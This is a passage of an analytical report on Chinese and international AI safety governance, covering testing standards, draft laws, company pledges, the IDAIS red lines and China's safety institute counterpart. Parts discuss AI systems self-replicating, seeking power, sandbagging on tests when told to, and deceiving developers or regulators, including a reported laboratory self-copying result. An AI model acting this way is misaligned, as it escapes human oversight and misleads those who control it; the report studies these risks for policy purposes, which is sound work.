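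TC260's 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern content that violates "socialist core values", nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, seven concern the rights of individuals, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. None is a frontier risk in its own right. In a passage on long-term risks, TC260 tells providers to focus on the use of AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons, but the question bank it requires does not have to include any questions on these uses.

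Some dangerous answers might fail the test anyway. Instructions for a chemical attack, for example, could count as promoting terrorism or as content that other laws prohibit. But the pass mark is far too lenient for answers about weapons. A chatbot can give 100 bad answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That rate may be tolerable for insults, but a single working recipe for a nerve agent could be a disaster.

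Loss of control is even harder to detect with a question bank, because the danger depends on what a model can do when it has tools and time, and the test measures only what a chatbot writes. Finding out whether a model can copy itself to another server requires giving it access to one and observing what it does. A model capable of deceiving its developers would presumably also do well on a written test. The regime also covers only services offered to the public in mainland China, so TC260's requirements don't apply to a powerful model that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

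Ng notes that regulators could extend the regime if they became worried, for instance by requiring developers to include biological weapons in their assessments. This would be institutionally easy because the regulator already sees models before release and can block them, powers that American officials did not have in 2024. But it lacks suitable tests, and the early signs were poor, since TC260's first draft of a national standard based on the document, from May 2024, did not specify the long-term risks. The final version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect in November 2025.

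Voluntary testing went slightly further. In April 2024 the AI Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body, launched a safety benchmark with CAICT. Most of it covers ethics, data and content, but it also includes questions about hazardous chemicals and about whether a model shows hostility to humanity.

### Two scholars' drafts of an AI law

A national law could fill these gaps, and in 2023 the government announced plans for one. Two groups of scholars wrote influential drafts, neither of which has official status. The Academy of Social Sciences published its model law in August 2023. The second draft came in March 2024 from a group led by Zhang Linghan, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law who sat on the UN's advisory body on AI. One of her six co-authors works at CAICT.

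| | Academy of Social Sciences | Zhang Linghan's group |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A new National AI Office | Existing government departments |
| Strictest control | A permit before research or release, for anything on a "negative list" | Registration and a yearly risk assessment for "critical AI" |
| Foundation models | Social responsibility reports, and a permit if they are on the list | "Critical" above an unspecified level of computing power, size and use |
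| Frontier safety | People can continuously supervise and control AI | Value alignment and regular safety reviews for general AI |

The Academy's permit is the only measure in either draft that could stop a dangerous model before anyone builds it. An applicant would need safety specialists, controllable technology and an emergency plan, and officials would normally decide within 45 days of accepting the application. But the draft leaves the content of the negative list to the regulator, so a frontier model might not be on it. Officials would also have to judge a model before it exists, when even its developers often cannot predict its capabilities. Webster (2023), in *Forum*, highlights the draft's separate provision on foundation models, which covers social responsibility reporting and is much milder.

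Zhang and colleagues come closer to Western proposals on frontier AI in that they would impose extra duties on large models for their scale, whatever their purpose. Developers of critical AI would need a dedicated safety team and an emergency plan, and regulators could carry out random inspections and tests. Their article on value alignment for general AI has no counterpart in the registration regime. However, the general list of what a risk assessment must cover includes bias and ethics review but does not name weapons or autonomous behaviour. Yearly assessments are also infrequent for companies that may release several models a year.

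The bigger weakness is the exemption for open-source models. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* notes that Zhang's group excluded free, open-source models from the law altogether, and Ng finds exemptions for open-source AI in both drafts. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu all release open models, so a broad exemption could leave many of China's most capable systems outside the law. Concordia AI judged that Zhang's draft favoured development more than the Academy's did, and its open-source exemption is probably the clearest example.

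### Legislation in late 2026

China still has no national AI law. The State Council listed a draft for preparation in its 2023 and 2024 legislative plans, then replaced it in 2025 with a looser promise to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI". Zhang Linghan argued in an official legal newspaper that the change did not make the law less urgent, since bills often leave these plans and return. That is true of Chinese lawmaking in general, but Zhang had written one of the drafts and so had reason to be hopeful about this law.

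Since then, officials have promised to speed up AI legislation but have not produced a bill. The State Council's May 2026 plan commits it to accelerating "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", but none of the 14 bills it was due to submit that year is an AI law, according to the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). On 3 November 2026 an official of the state planning commission again promised to speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" law, Caixin reported. Three days later, with no domestic AI law yet in place, the legislature ratified the agreement to establish WAICO, an international AI organisation (People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)).

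Lawmakers have made one smaller change by adding Article 20 to the Cybersecurity Law, which directs the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention and security supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that it creates no detailed duties for companies. Article 20 puts the principle of development and safety into statute but does not resolve the conflict between them.

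The scholars' drafts are therefore weak evidence of what Chinese law will eventually require. The Party gave itself until 2029 and can act through standards and existing regulators, so the slow pace doesn't prove that leaders have lost interest in safety. But so far it is hard to name a binding requirement on frontier risk that followed from the Third Plenum, which weakens the claim that it was a turning point.

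### What companies promised

Zhipu AI was one of 16 companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and how they would keep their models below that level. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the Chinese government did not join the governments' statement at Seoul.

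Seventeen companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, agreed to the AI Industry Alliance's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, so the pledge covered most of the country's major developers. They promised to take "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives" and to advance frontier safety research, for example on AI agents and robots. The open-source promise matters because the draft laws would have left much open-source development unregulated, but each company can decide for itself what is "appropriate".

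Little is publicly known about whether the companies have kept their promises. Zhipu does not appear to have published a framework by the Paris deadline. The 17 companies set no timetable for fulfilling their pledges. Concordia AI reviewed the pledges in January 2025 and found that the details of implementation were unclear and that companies revealed little about their internal safety practices.

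The most promising follow-up came from the alliance itself, which held workshops with CAICT in late 2024 on dangers such as cyberattacks by AI agents. The two also announced plans for norms on assessing the safety of agents. If the norms were published along with test results, outsiders would at least have a way to hold the companies accountable.

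## Red lines agreed by Chinese and Western scientists

Some Chinese and Western scientists wanted limits that would be the same for everyone, unlike the companies' pledges. They met in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a Track 2 series that Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Stuart Russell started at Ditchley Park in October 2023. Participants in the first meeting called in general terms for research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), an announcement from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley. At the second meeting, in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, participants named five red lines.

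### What counts as a red line

A red line is a capability or behaviour that nobody should allow in an AI system. It is absolute, so a developer can't justify crossing it by pointing to a model's benefits.

A risk threshold, by contrast, is the level of risk people will accept. A government might tolerate a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model causes a thousand deaths. Applying that threshold requires estimating the chance, which is hard. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says that a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than its risk, and that companies increasingly rely on capability thresholds, which are predefined abilities that require extra safeguards.

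Some companies also call these thresholds red lines. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a "red line" capability in Anthropic's policy as one that would be too dangerous under the company's existing safeguards. Anthropic promised to develop stronger safeguards for models with such capabilities. It could then release the model, which a red line in the strict sense would forbid.

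An ethical principle, such as keeping AI under human control, gives developers a goal but no definite point at which they have failed to meet it. Premier Li Qiang's "red line" at Davos was closer to such a principle.

The scientists in Beijing had no power to make their red lines law, though a red line could become a legal ban. Legal bans usually cover what people do with AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that where these jurisdictions prohibit anything about general-purpose AI, they mostly prohibit uses. The international debate on red lines is mainly about dangerous capabilities, which developers would have to show a model lacks before releasing it.

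### The Beijing statement

The five lines in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) do not all limit the same kind of thing:

| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | What the line limits |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by creating new systems of similar or greater ability | An ability |
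| Power seeking | Take actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | An action |
| Assisting weapon development | Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention | An effect |
| Cyberattacks | Be able to carry out cyberattacks autonomously that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm | An ability |
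| Deception | Be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | An ability |

A model crosses the cyberattack red line if it is able to launch a ruinous attack, even if it never does, but it crosses the power-seeking line only if it actually seeks power. The deception line covers only misleading designers or regulators about the other four dangers, so a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not cross it.

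All five red lines restrict machines, and none would stop people from gradually handing decisions over to them. One signatory, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has tried to fill that gap by adding "human redlines" to the AI ones in a set of slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*. Zeng also warns there against giving up "meaningful and sufficient" human control.

The signatories asked governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, so that officials would know about the most advanced AI in their countries and could stem the spread of dangerous models. National regulators would then adopt matching rules, subject to an international audit. A country that failed the audit would lose access to global markets. This is the closest the statement comes to a sanction, and it depends on the large markets, chiefly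 the United States, China and the European Union, being willing to shut out one another's products.

Developers would have to show convincingly that a model will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests, numerical guarantees or mathematical proofs. The signatories also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety.

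IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 24 signatories, just over half of them from China. They include Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yao, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, also signed, as did Xue Lan of Tsinghua, whom the Carnegie Endowment calls an important outside adviser to the State Council. Concordia AI reported that UK government officials signed too, but none appear on IDAIS's list. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed, but nobody from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic did, so the American companies that then led the field had not made even an informal commitment.

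On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to IDAIS. The Financial Times, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a sign of tacit endorsement. That may be right, but expressing enthusiasm at a private meeting commits an official to very little. TC260's framework, released that September, prohibited neither self-replication nor power seeking.

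### The paper in *Science*

In May 2024 the journal *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by 25 authors including Bengio, Hinton, Yao, Xue Lan, Zhang Ya-Qin and Russell. They repeated the request for a third of research budgets, this time for safety and ethical use together, and estimated that only 1 to 3% of AI publications dealt with safety. At Concordia AI's forum at the World AI Conference, one speaker who called for clear red lines asked for a smaller share, 10%.

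The authors asked governments to:

- set up expert bodies with enough money and authority to act quickly
- require developers to register key facts about frontier systems and report incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns
- give outside auditors deep access to models from the start of development
- hold developers liable for harms that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented
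- be ready, for exceptionally capable future models, to license development, restrict autonomy, halt work and demand security that can withstand state-backed hackers.

Companies would meanwhile publish "if-then" commitments, stating which safety measures they would take if they found particular "red-line capabilities" in their systems. As in Anthropic's use of the term, finding such a capability triggers a response that might fall short of stopping. Under the Beijing statement, which several of the authors had signed two months earlier, no system should have the capability at all. The people who did most to popularise red lines had evidently not settled whether crossing one means "stop" or "add safeguards". The paper is more useful to a legislator than the statement because it sets out what should happen after a red-line capability is found.

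### The Venice statement

The third meeting, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on enforcing the Beijing lines, according to its organisers' release, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) argued that because the risks of AI are global, states should treat safety as a shared good and keep it separate from their competition over capabilities.

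In economics, a public good is something that everyone benefits from whether or not they paid for it. If one country prevents a runaway system from spreading, the rest are safer without having done anything, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. That is a good argument for an agreement to share the work. Chinese diplomacy uses a similar phrase differently. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) reports that when Premier Li Qiang called AI an international public good in July 2025, he was talking about AI itself and tied the idea to help for poorer countries.

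The scientists proposed three arrangements.

To prepare for emergencies, national AI safety authorities would agree on model registration, incident reports, contingency plans and tripwires (preset warning signs that trigger a response). An international body would bring the authorities together and make sure each country had a minimum set of measures.

The safety assurance proposal would require developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing five. It introduced an early-warning threshold, a level of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Limited testing would be enough for models below the threshold, but developers of models above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could require independent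 experts to approve the case before any further training or release. Outside auditors would get access to the developer's staff, systems and records. Monitoring would continue after release, since models may behave unpredictably when they interact with one another.

**Independent research on safety and verification.** Governments and philanthropists would pay for research worldwide into making advanced AI safe and methods for checking what developers, and eventually states, claim about their systems. Their funding would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research and development, a looser target than the one-third share called for in Beijing.

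About 30 people signed the Venice statement, again including Yao, Xue Lan and Fu Ying. Other signatories included Sam Bowman of Anthropic, a leading American AI developer; Kwok-Yan Lam, the head of Singapore's AI safety institute; and Ong Chen Hui, an executive of a Singaporean government agency.

The safety case is the most valuable idea here and the hardest to carry out. Engineers can make such a case for a bridge because they understand steel, but the Venice signatories wrote that the science needed to control advanced AI did not exist yet. If states applied the requirement strictly, it would stop development above the threshold until that science existed. They could avoid this by applying it loosely, but then it would add little to ordinary testing.

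### Shanghai in 2025 and London in 2026

By the fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists were describing deception as a present danger. They wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts. They again asked for safety assurance and for research on systems that are safe by design.

The Shanghai signatories also asked for "global verifiable" red lines on behaviour, meaning actions that an AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Three of the five Beijing lines had instead restricted an AI's abilities. The scientists may have moved towards behaviour because existing models seem to have much of the ability to deceive, which makes banning it awkward. Behavioural lines are easier to defend but give less warning, since a model crosses one only when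 it takes a forbidden action.

The Chinese signatories were also closer to the state. They included Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's artificial intelligence institute, and one of his CAICT colleagues. A co-founder of the start-up StepFun also signed.

The London meeting of April 2026 dropped the term "red line". Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the meeting's statement in full. The statement is about criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it mentions loss of control only as a risk further ahead. The signatories wanted governments and developers to agree, through a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", on levels of cyber capability that would trigger testing and delay a release. They added that delay matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them.

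The scientists had said in Beijing that no system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks autonomously. They wrote in London that some frontier systems could now execute attacks that once took specialists weeks, but did not discuss whether a red line had been crossed. They asked for early access for defenders, identity checks on users and better protection of hospitals and power grids. These requests are sensible, but they aim to limit the harm from a capability that the same group had wanted to rule out two years earlier. The narrower subject probably also suits diplomacy, since neither Washington nor Beijing wants terrorists to have such tools.

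The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, took up the idea and urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Governments had announced no such agreement by early December. The campaign's workshops settled on six areas, including weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, manipulation of the public and children's safety.

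### A lie told to order and a copy made in a laboratory

The Beijing line on deception limits a model's ability to deceive, even when the model is following orders. For example, a model that is honest unless told to hide its abilities would cross the line if it could consistently obey a tester's order to do badly in a biology test, leading a second team that didn't know about the order to rate it as harmless. This strictness is practical because a developer who needs a regulator's approval might give such an order. Wikipedia's *Global call for ai red lines* likewise describes lines on behaviour as covering what AI systems must never do "even if asked to".

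Any model that writes good fiction can probably lie on request, so a red line against the mere ability to deceive would be useless because every capable chatbot would already have crossed it. The Beijing statement partly avoids this problem by covering only models that reliably fool designers or regulators about one of the four other dangers. The Venice statement offers a better answer for the remaining cases. A model that deceives only when instructed has the ability but not the inclination, which is a good reason to treat it as past the early-warning threshold and require a safety case.

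The Beijing red line on self-copying applies to copying without "explicit human approval and assistance". A model might be able to copy itself only in a laboratory where researchers have given it access to its own files and a spare server. If the researchers told the model to copy itself, they approved the copying, but if they only gave it access, it is unclear whether that counts as assistance.

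Laboratory results have to count as evidence, because otherwise the first valid proof that a system had crossed a red line would be its escape. But the laboratory set-up may remove obstacles that protect people outside, such as guarded files and the cost of hardware. How much a self-copying experiment proves therefore depends on the model. A company can lock away the files of a closed model, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether that model could escape. Anyone can download an open-weight model and recreate the set-up at home, so the same result is much more worrying.

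The wording of the red lines has already mattered in practice. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models could copy themselves without human help, and said this crossed the red line. In tests from July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory found that no model crossed its own red line for self-replication. Both results may be correct, because the two groups defined the red line differently.

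### Who decides that a line is crossed

Under the Beijing and Venice proposals, the developer presents the evidence, the national regulator judges it, and an international audit or body checks the regulator. None of the statements specifies the regulator, the international body, or what happens if two countries disagree. In practice, anyone who can test a model can announce that it has crossed a red line, as researchers at Fudan did, and the developer can ignore the announcement.

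Leaving the decision to developers is risky. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of experts, several respondents doubted that a company would halt work after breaching a threshold, because its competitors would carry on. Several stressed outside evaluation and lines defined in law. A national regulator has a milder version of the same conflict of interest when the model is the country's best. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on the test, the pass mark and the consequence of failing before anyone has a model near the line, because a company that stood to lose would lobby over all three.

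### Objections and replies

The red lines are vaguely worded. For example, if an AI agent running a company's advertising won itself a bigger budget, it would be unclear from the Beijing text whether that "unduly" increased its power. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) makes the same criticism of thresholds generally, arguing that a phrase like "meaningful uplift" for weapon makers identifies the right worry but is not quantitative enough to enforce consistently.

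However, a more precise red line can be worse at preventing the danger behind it. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided on red lines. One said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from that danger. For example, a ban on copying more than a certain number of files would be clear but would miss the point. Treaties can work with broad terms. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans agents that have no peaceful justification without listing them, so it also covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972. But it has no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme while a party to it. Vague wording is tolerable if somebody has the authority to interpret it and check compliance, but no body has that authority for the red lines.

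The second complaint is that nobody enforces the red lines. The signatories proposed audits and market access for this reason. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies behind the voluntary Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, including Zhipu, whose chief executive had signed the red lines in Beijing. It found that compliance elsewhere was patchy. The London signatories seem to have asked for a legal compact because of this record. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, national law offers little to build on because existing practice is least developed where the potential harm is worst.

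Finally, almost none of the signatories speak for a government, and the organisers invited people who were likely to agree. The usual reply is to cite a historical precedent. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares Venice with the 1955 manifesto in which Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell called on scientists from East and West to warn about nuclear weapons. The manifesto led to the Pugwash conferences, where Soviet and Western scientists worked on ideas that later helped arms control. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he has an interest in the flattering comparison. He also leaves out that the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came eight years after the manifesto, and only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments.

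Scientists without a mandate can still change what their institutions do. Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed yellow warning lines and red lines in July 2024, and two of the laboratory's researchers signed the Venice statement that September. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the roadmap the laboratory published in December, set out early-warning thresholds in nearly the same terms as the statement. The laboratory's July 2025 framework turned these thresholds into tests. These steps were taken within one state-backed laboratory and bind no company, but they are the clearest case so far of the red lines reaching the people who build Chinese AI.

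## Joint safety research and China's counterpart to an AI safety institute

Red lines are useful only if someone can tell how close a model is to crossing one, which takes research. Countries can do this research separately, or they can cooperate in four ways: agreeing on vocabulary, doing research jointly, testing models jointly, and telling each other about incidents in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did.

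### What each form of cooperation reveals

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks for a country that cooperates with a rival on AI safety. The work could make AI more capable everywhere, or it could help the rival in particular to catch up. It could expose secrets. It could also give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as a hidden backdoor in shared software. The size of these risks depends heavily on the form of cooperation:

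| Form | Example | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Both sides define "loss of control" | How the other side thinks about the subject, and little else |
| Joint research | Scientists develop a way to check how much computing power a training run used | Research methods, and details of chips or data centres if the work depends on them |
| Joint testing | Experts from both countries test whether a model can help with a cyberattack | What the model can do, how to get the most out of it, and which attacks the testers fear |
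| Exchange of incident reports | One government warns another that hackers have got round a model's safeguards | A weakness that works until someone fixes it |

Joint testing reveals the most to a rival, because the methods used to draw out a model's best performance can also improve a product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which some developers have since built into their models. A test for a dangerous ability can also help anyone who wants that ability measure their progress toward it. And testing whether AI could attack a country's power grid may require knowing how the grid works. Rivals could safely test together for bias or false statements, but they would learn little about frontier risk.

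Incident reports are easier to share safely. Governments could agree in advance on what counts as an incident and who is told what, then report the type and severity at once and withhold the technique until developers have fixed the flaw. These reports would add to the existing public databases, which rely on news articles and miss whatever companies don't disclose.

### Glossaries, biosecurity talks and a count of papers

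Chinese and Western experts made their most visible progress in 2024 on defining shared terms. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and CISS, the security studies centre at Tsinghua, had run a Track 2 dialogue on AI in national security since 2019. They met in neutral countries, and the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the meetings, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Brookings (2025) recounted at a public event that participants found early on that without shared definitions they could not be sure what the other side meant on critical questions.

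In August 2024 each team published its own glossary. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) opens with the definition of a weapon, which reflects the dialogue's military focus. The American team has kept adding to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), most recently in January 2026. The two teams turned to AI risk in Munich in February 2025. They proposed 20 terms and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). Parallel glossaries help diplomats see where the two sides disagree, but they don't give the two countries a common definition to write into an agreement.

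The first discussions between China and the West on the overlap between AI and biosecurity took place in 2024, according to Concordia AI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, launched an AI-Bio Forum in April, and INHR added biology to the agenda of its separate series of AI dialogues. Concordia AI mentions no findings or agreements from either.

Several Chinese experts also signed the Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence. Its signatories called for closer global scientific cooperation, for risk assessment, and for AI to be treated as a global public good. The Venice statement applied that phrase only to AI safety.

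Chinese institutions published about seven papers a month on frontier AI safety in 2023 and 18 a month in 2024, according to Concordia AI's database. The database covers April 2023 to mid-December 2024, so the 2023 average presumably leaves out the first quarter. Most of the papers were about alignment or robustness (keeping a model's behaviour stable when users try to trick it). The monthly rate stayed level during 2024, and Concordia AI suggests that interest may have stopped rising.

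The increase is large enough that it is probably real, though Concordia AI decides what counts as frontier safety, and the count does not show whether safety research grew faster than Chinese AI research as a whole. The rise in "key" research groups is harder to interpret. These groups, which each have a researcher who has led at least three frontier safety papers, grew from 11 in May to 24 in December. Concordia AI takes this as a sign that more scientists are making safety their main subject. But the longer the database runs, the more time researchers have to reach three papers, so some of the rise would have happened even without such a shift.

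Some of this research was already joint. Bucknall and colleagues found that since 2017 American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country, although most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Scientists had arranged these collaborations with hardly any help from their governments.

### Why China had no single institute in 2024

Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes at Bletchley in November 2023. China did not follow in 2024, but several Chinese bodies did parts of the same work. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* (Elmgren and Guest, 2024), a review of public sources, looked for government-linked institutions that did what the British and American institutes do, namely technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. It picked out five:

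- CAICT tested models on its Fangsheng platform, mostly for harmful content, but also for whether a model demanded rights for itself.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory published SALAD-Bench, a set of tests that includes questions on biological, chemical and cyber weapons.
- TC260 wrote the standards.
- Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, led by Xue Lan, organised international meetings.
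- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, hosted safety forums and helped run IDAIS.

China therefore had plenty of candidates. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes months of competition in which groups bid for the role and argued over who should lead. The Beijing and Shanghai city governments each set up a safety body. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and in September showed a UN audience a slide about a national network with a slightly different name. Websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. Naming any one of these bodies would have meant passing over the others, and the Party leadership's most authoritative endorsement of AI safety came only in July, at the Third Plenum. These two facts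 are probably enough to explain the delay in naming a counterpart.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some Chinese experts attended parts of the meeting as individuals. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) reports three explanations that observers offered for China's absence: its bureaucracy had moved too slowly, the organisers wanted only "like-minded" partners, or Chinese officials feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. DigiChina concludes that the reason is unclear.

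Later events suggest that China's lack of an institute was not the only reason for its absence from the Network. China presented an institute in February 2025. That December, the Network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. It still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026, according to the British institute (UK AISI, 2026). It is not publicly known whether China ever asked to join, so politics on either side could explain its absence.

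China stayed outside the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and so missed the most revealing kind of cooperation. In the Network's *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), members agreed to build a shared scientific basis for assessing risk, possibly through joint assessments. They wanted assessments to be reproducible and lead to specific safeguards, though each member may apply the results as it likes. The Network also ran a pilot test with British and Singaporean software. The British and American institutes had gone further by jointly testing OpenAI's o1 model before its release.

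### CnAISDA

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a coalition of eight existing institutions, made its public debut at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its members include four of the five bodies on Elmgren and Guest's list (all but TC260), counting Xue's institute as part of Tsinghua. The other members are Peking University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Center for Information Industry Development, which belongs to the industry ministry. The center had done little on AI safety, and Singer and colleagues suggest it may provide administrative support or represent industry's interests. The municipal safety bodies in Beijing and Shanghai are not members.

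Canada, France and India also built their institutes from existing organisations. In China, this also spared the government from choosing one organisation over the others. The association's name varies with the audience. The English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name puts development first and calls the body a research network.

CnAISDA's website describes its task as "representing China in dialogue and collaboration" with similar institutes abroad. Its founding document calls for a system in which countries consult on AI risk mainly through the UN while safety institutes exchange good practice. Under its proposals, the world would know about the most advanced AI systems and be able to stop dangerous models from spreading. The English text also calls for "early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text is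 weaker, calling only for early warning about such systems, without thresholds.

In October 2025 AI Frontiers found that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. Britain's institute started with about £50 million a year and has employed more than 100 people. CnAISDA's official standing has become clearer since its launch. Fu Ying, the former vice foreign minister, said then only that it had government support, which an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning body, has since confirmed.

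CnAISDA's known activities are mostly meetings. At the World AI Conference in July 2025, it held panels on subjects such as verification and risks from AI agents, and it reissued the Chinese companies' safety commitments with slightly more emphasis on frontier risk. DeepSeek had signed the original version but did not sign this one. A year later in Shanghai, CnAISDA held a closed-door discussion of testing and standards with more than 70 people, including conference delegates from the United States, Britain, Singapore and India. According to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026), Andrew Yao presented his Tsinghua team's work on automated testing of frontier models, and participants discussed whether countries could recognise one another's safety standards.

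American law makes cooperation harder. In March 2025 the United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence on its Entity List, which bars American organisations from trading with it or transferring technology to it. They may still talk to its scientists, but it isn't clear when a conversation counts as technology transfer, and lawyers tend to advise caution.

### A voice abroad or an influence at home?

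Singer and colleagues regard CnAISDA mainly as a body for talking to other countries. It launched in Paris, published in English and took on none of the testing that the British institute does. They think the government backed it chiefly to take part in international discussions. In a later AI Frontiers article, the same three researchers called it "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

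However, they also think the association may be influencing China's leaders. Fu, Yao and Xue all had good connections in government, and the association gave them a formal platform. In April 2025, two months after the launch, the Politburo held a study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

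The timing is weak evidence that CnAISDA influenced the Politburo. The same experts had advised officials for years, and the Third Plenum had already asked for oversight of AI safety before CnAISDA existed. If the experts did influence the Politburo, they could have done so without the association. CnAISDA could more plausibly matter at home because it represents China among foreign testers and needs results to show them, which gives its members a reason to test for the same risks. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used the British institute's Inspect software for its own tests. This incentive could raise the quality of Chinese testing without any new rule. But nobody has yet traced a binding Chinese requirement to CnAISDA, so its record better fits the view that it serves to represent China abroad.

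### The Singapore Consensus

The fullest research agenda that Chinese and Western experts have agreed on came out of two conferences hosted by Singapore. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) followed a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua sat on the eight-member planning committee. The contributors, who spoke only for themselves, included people from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They divided AI safety research into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release.

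Chinese participation was greater at the second conference, in May 2026. Yao, Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI joined the steering committee. One of the three lead writers was from Concordia AI, and contributors included staff from CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds a fourth research area, making society more resilient, because misuse was growing despite efforts to prevent it.

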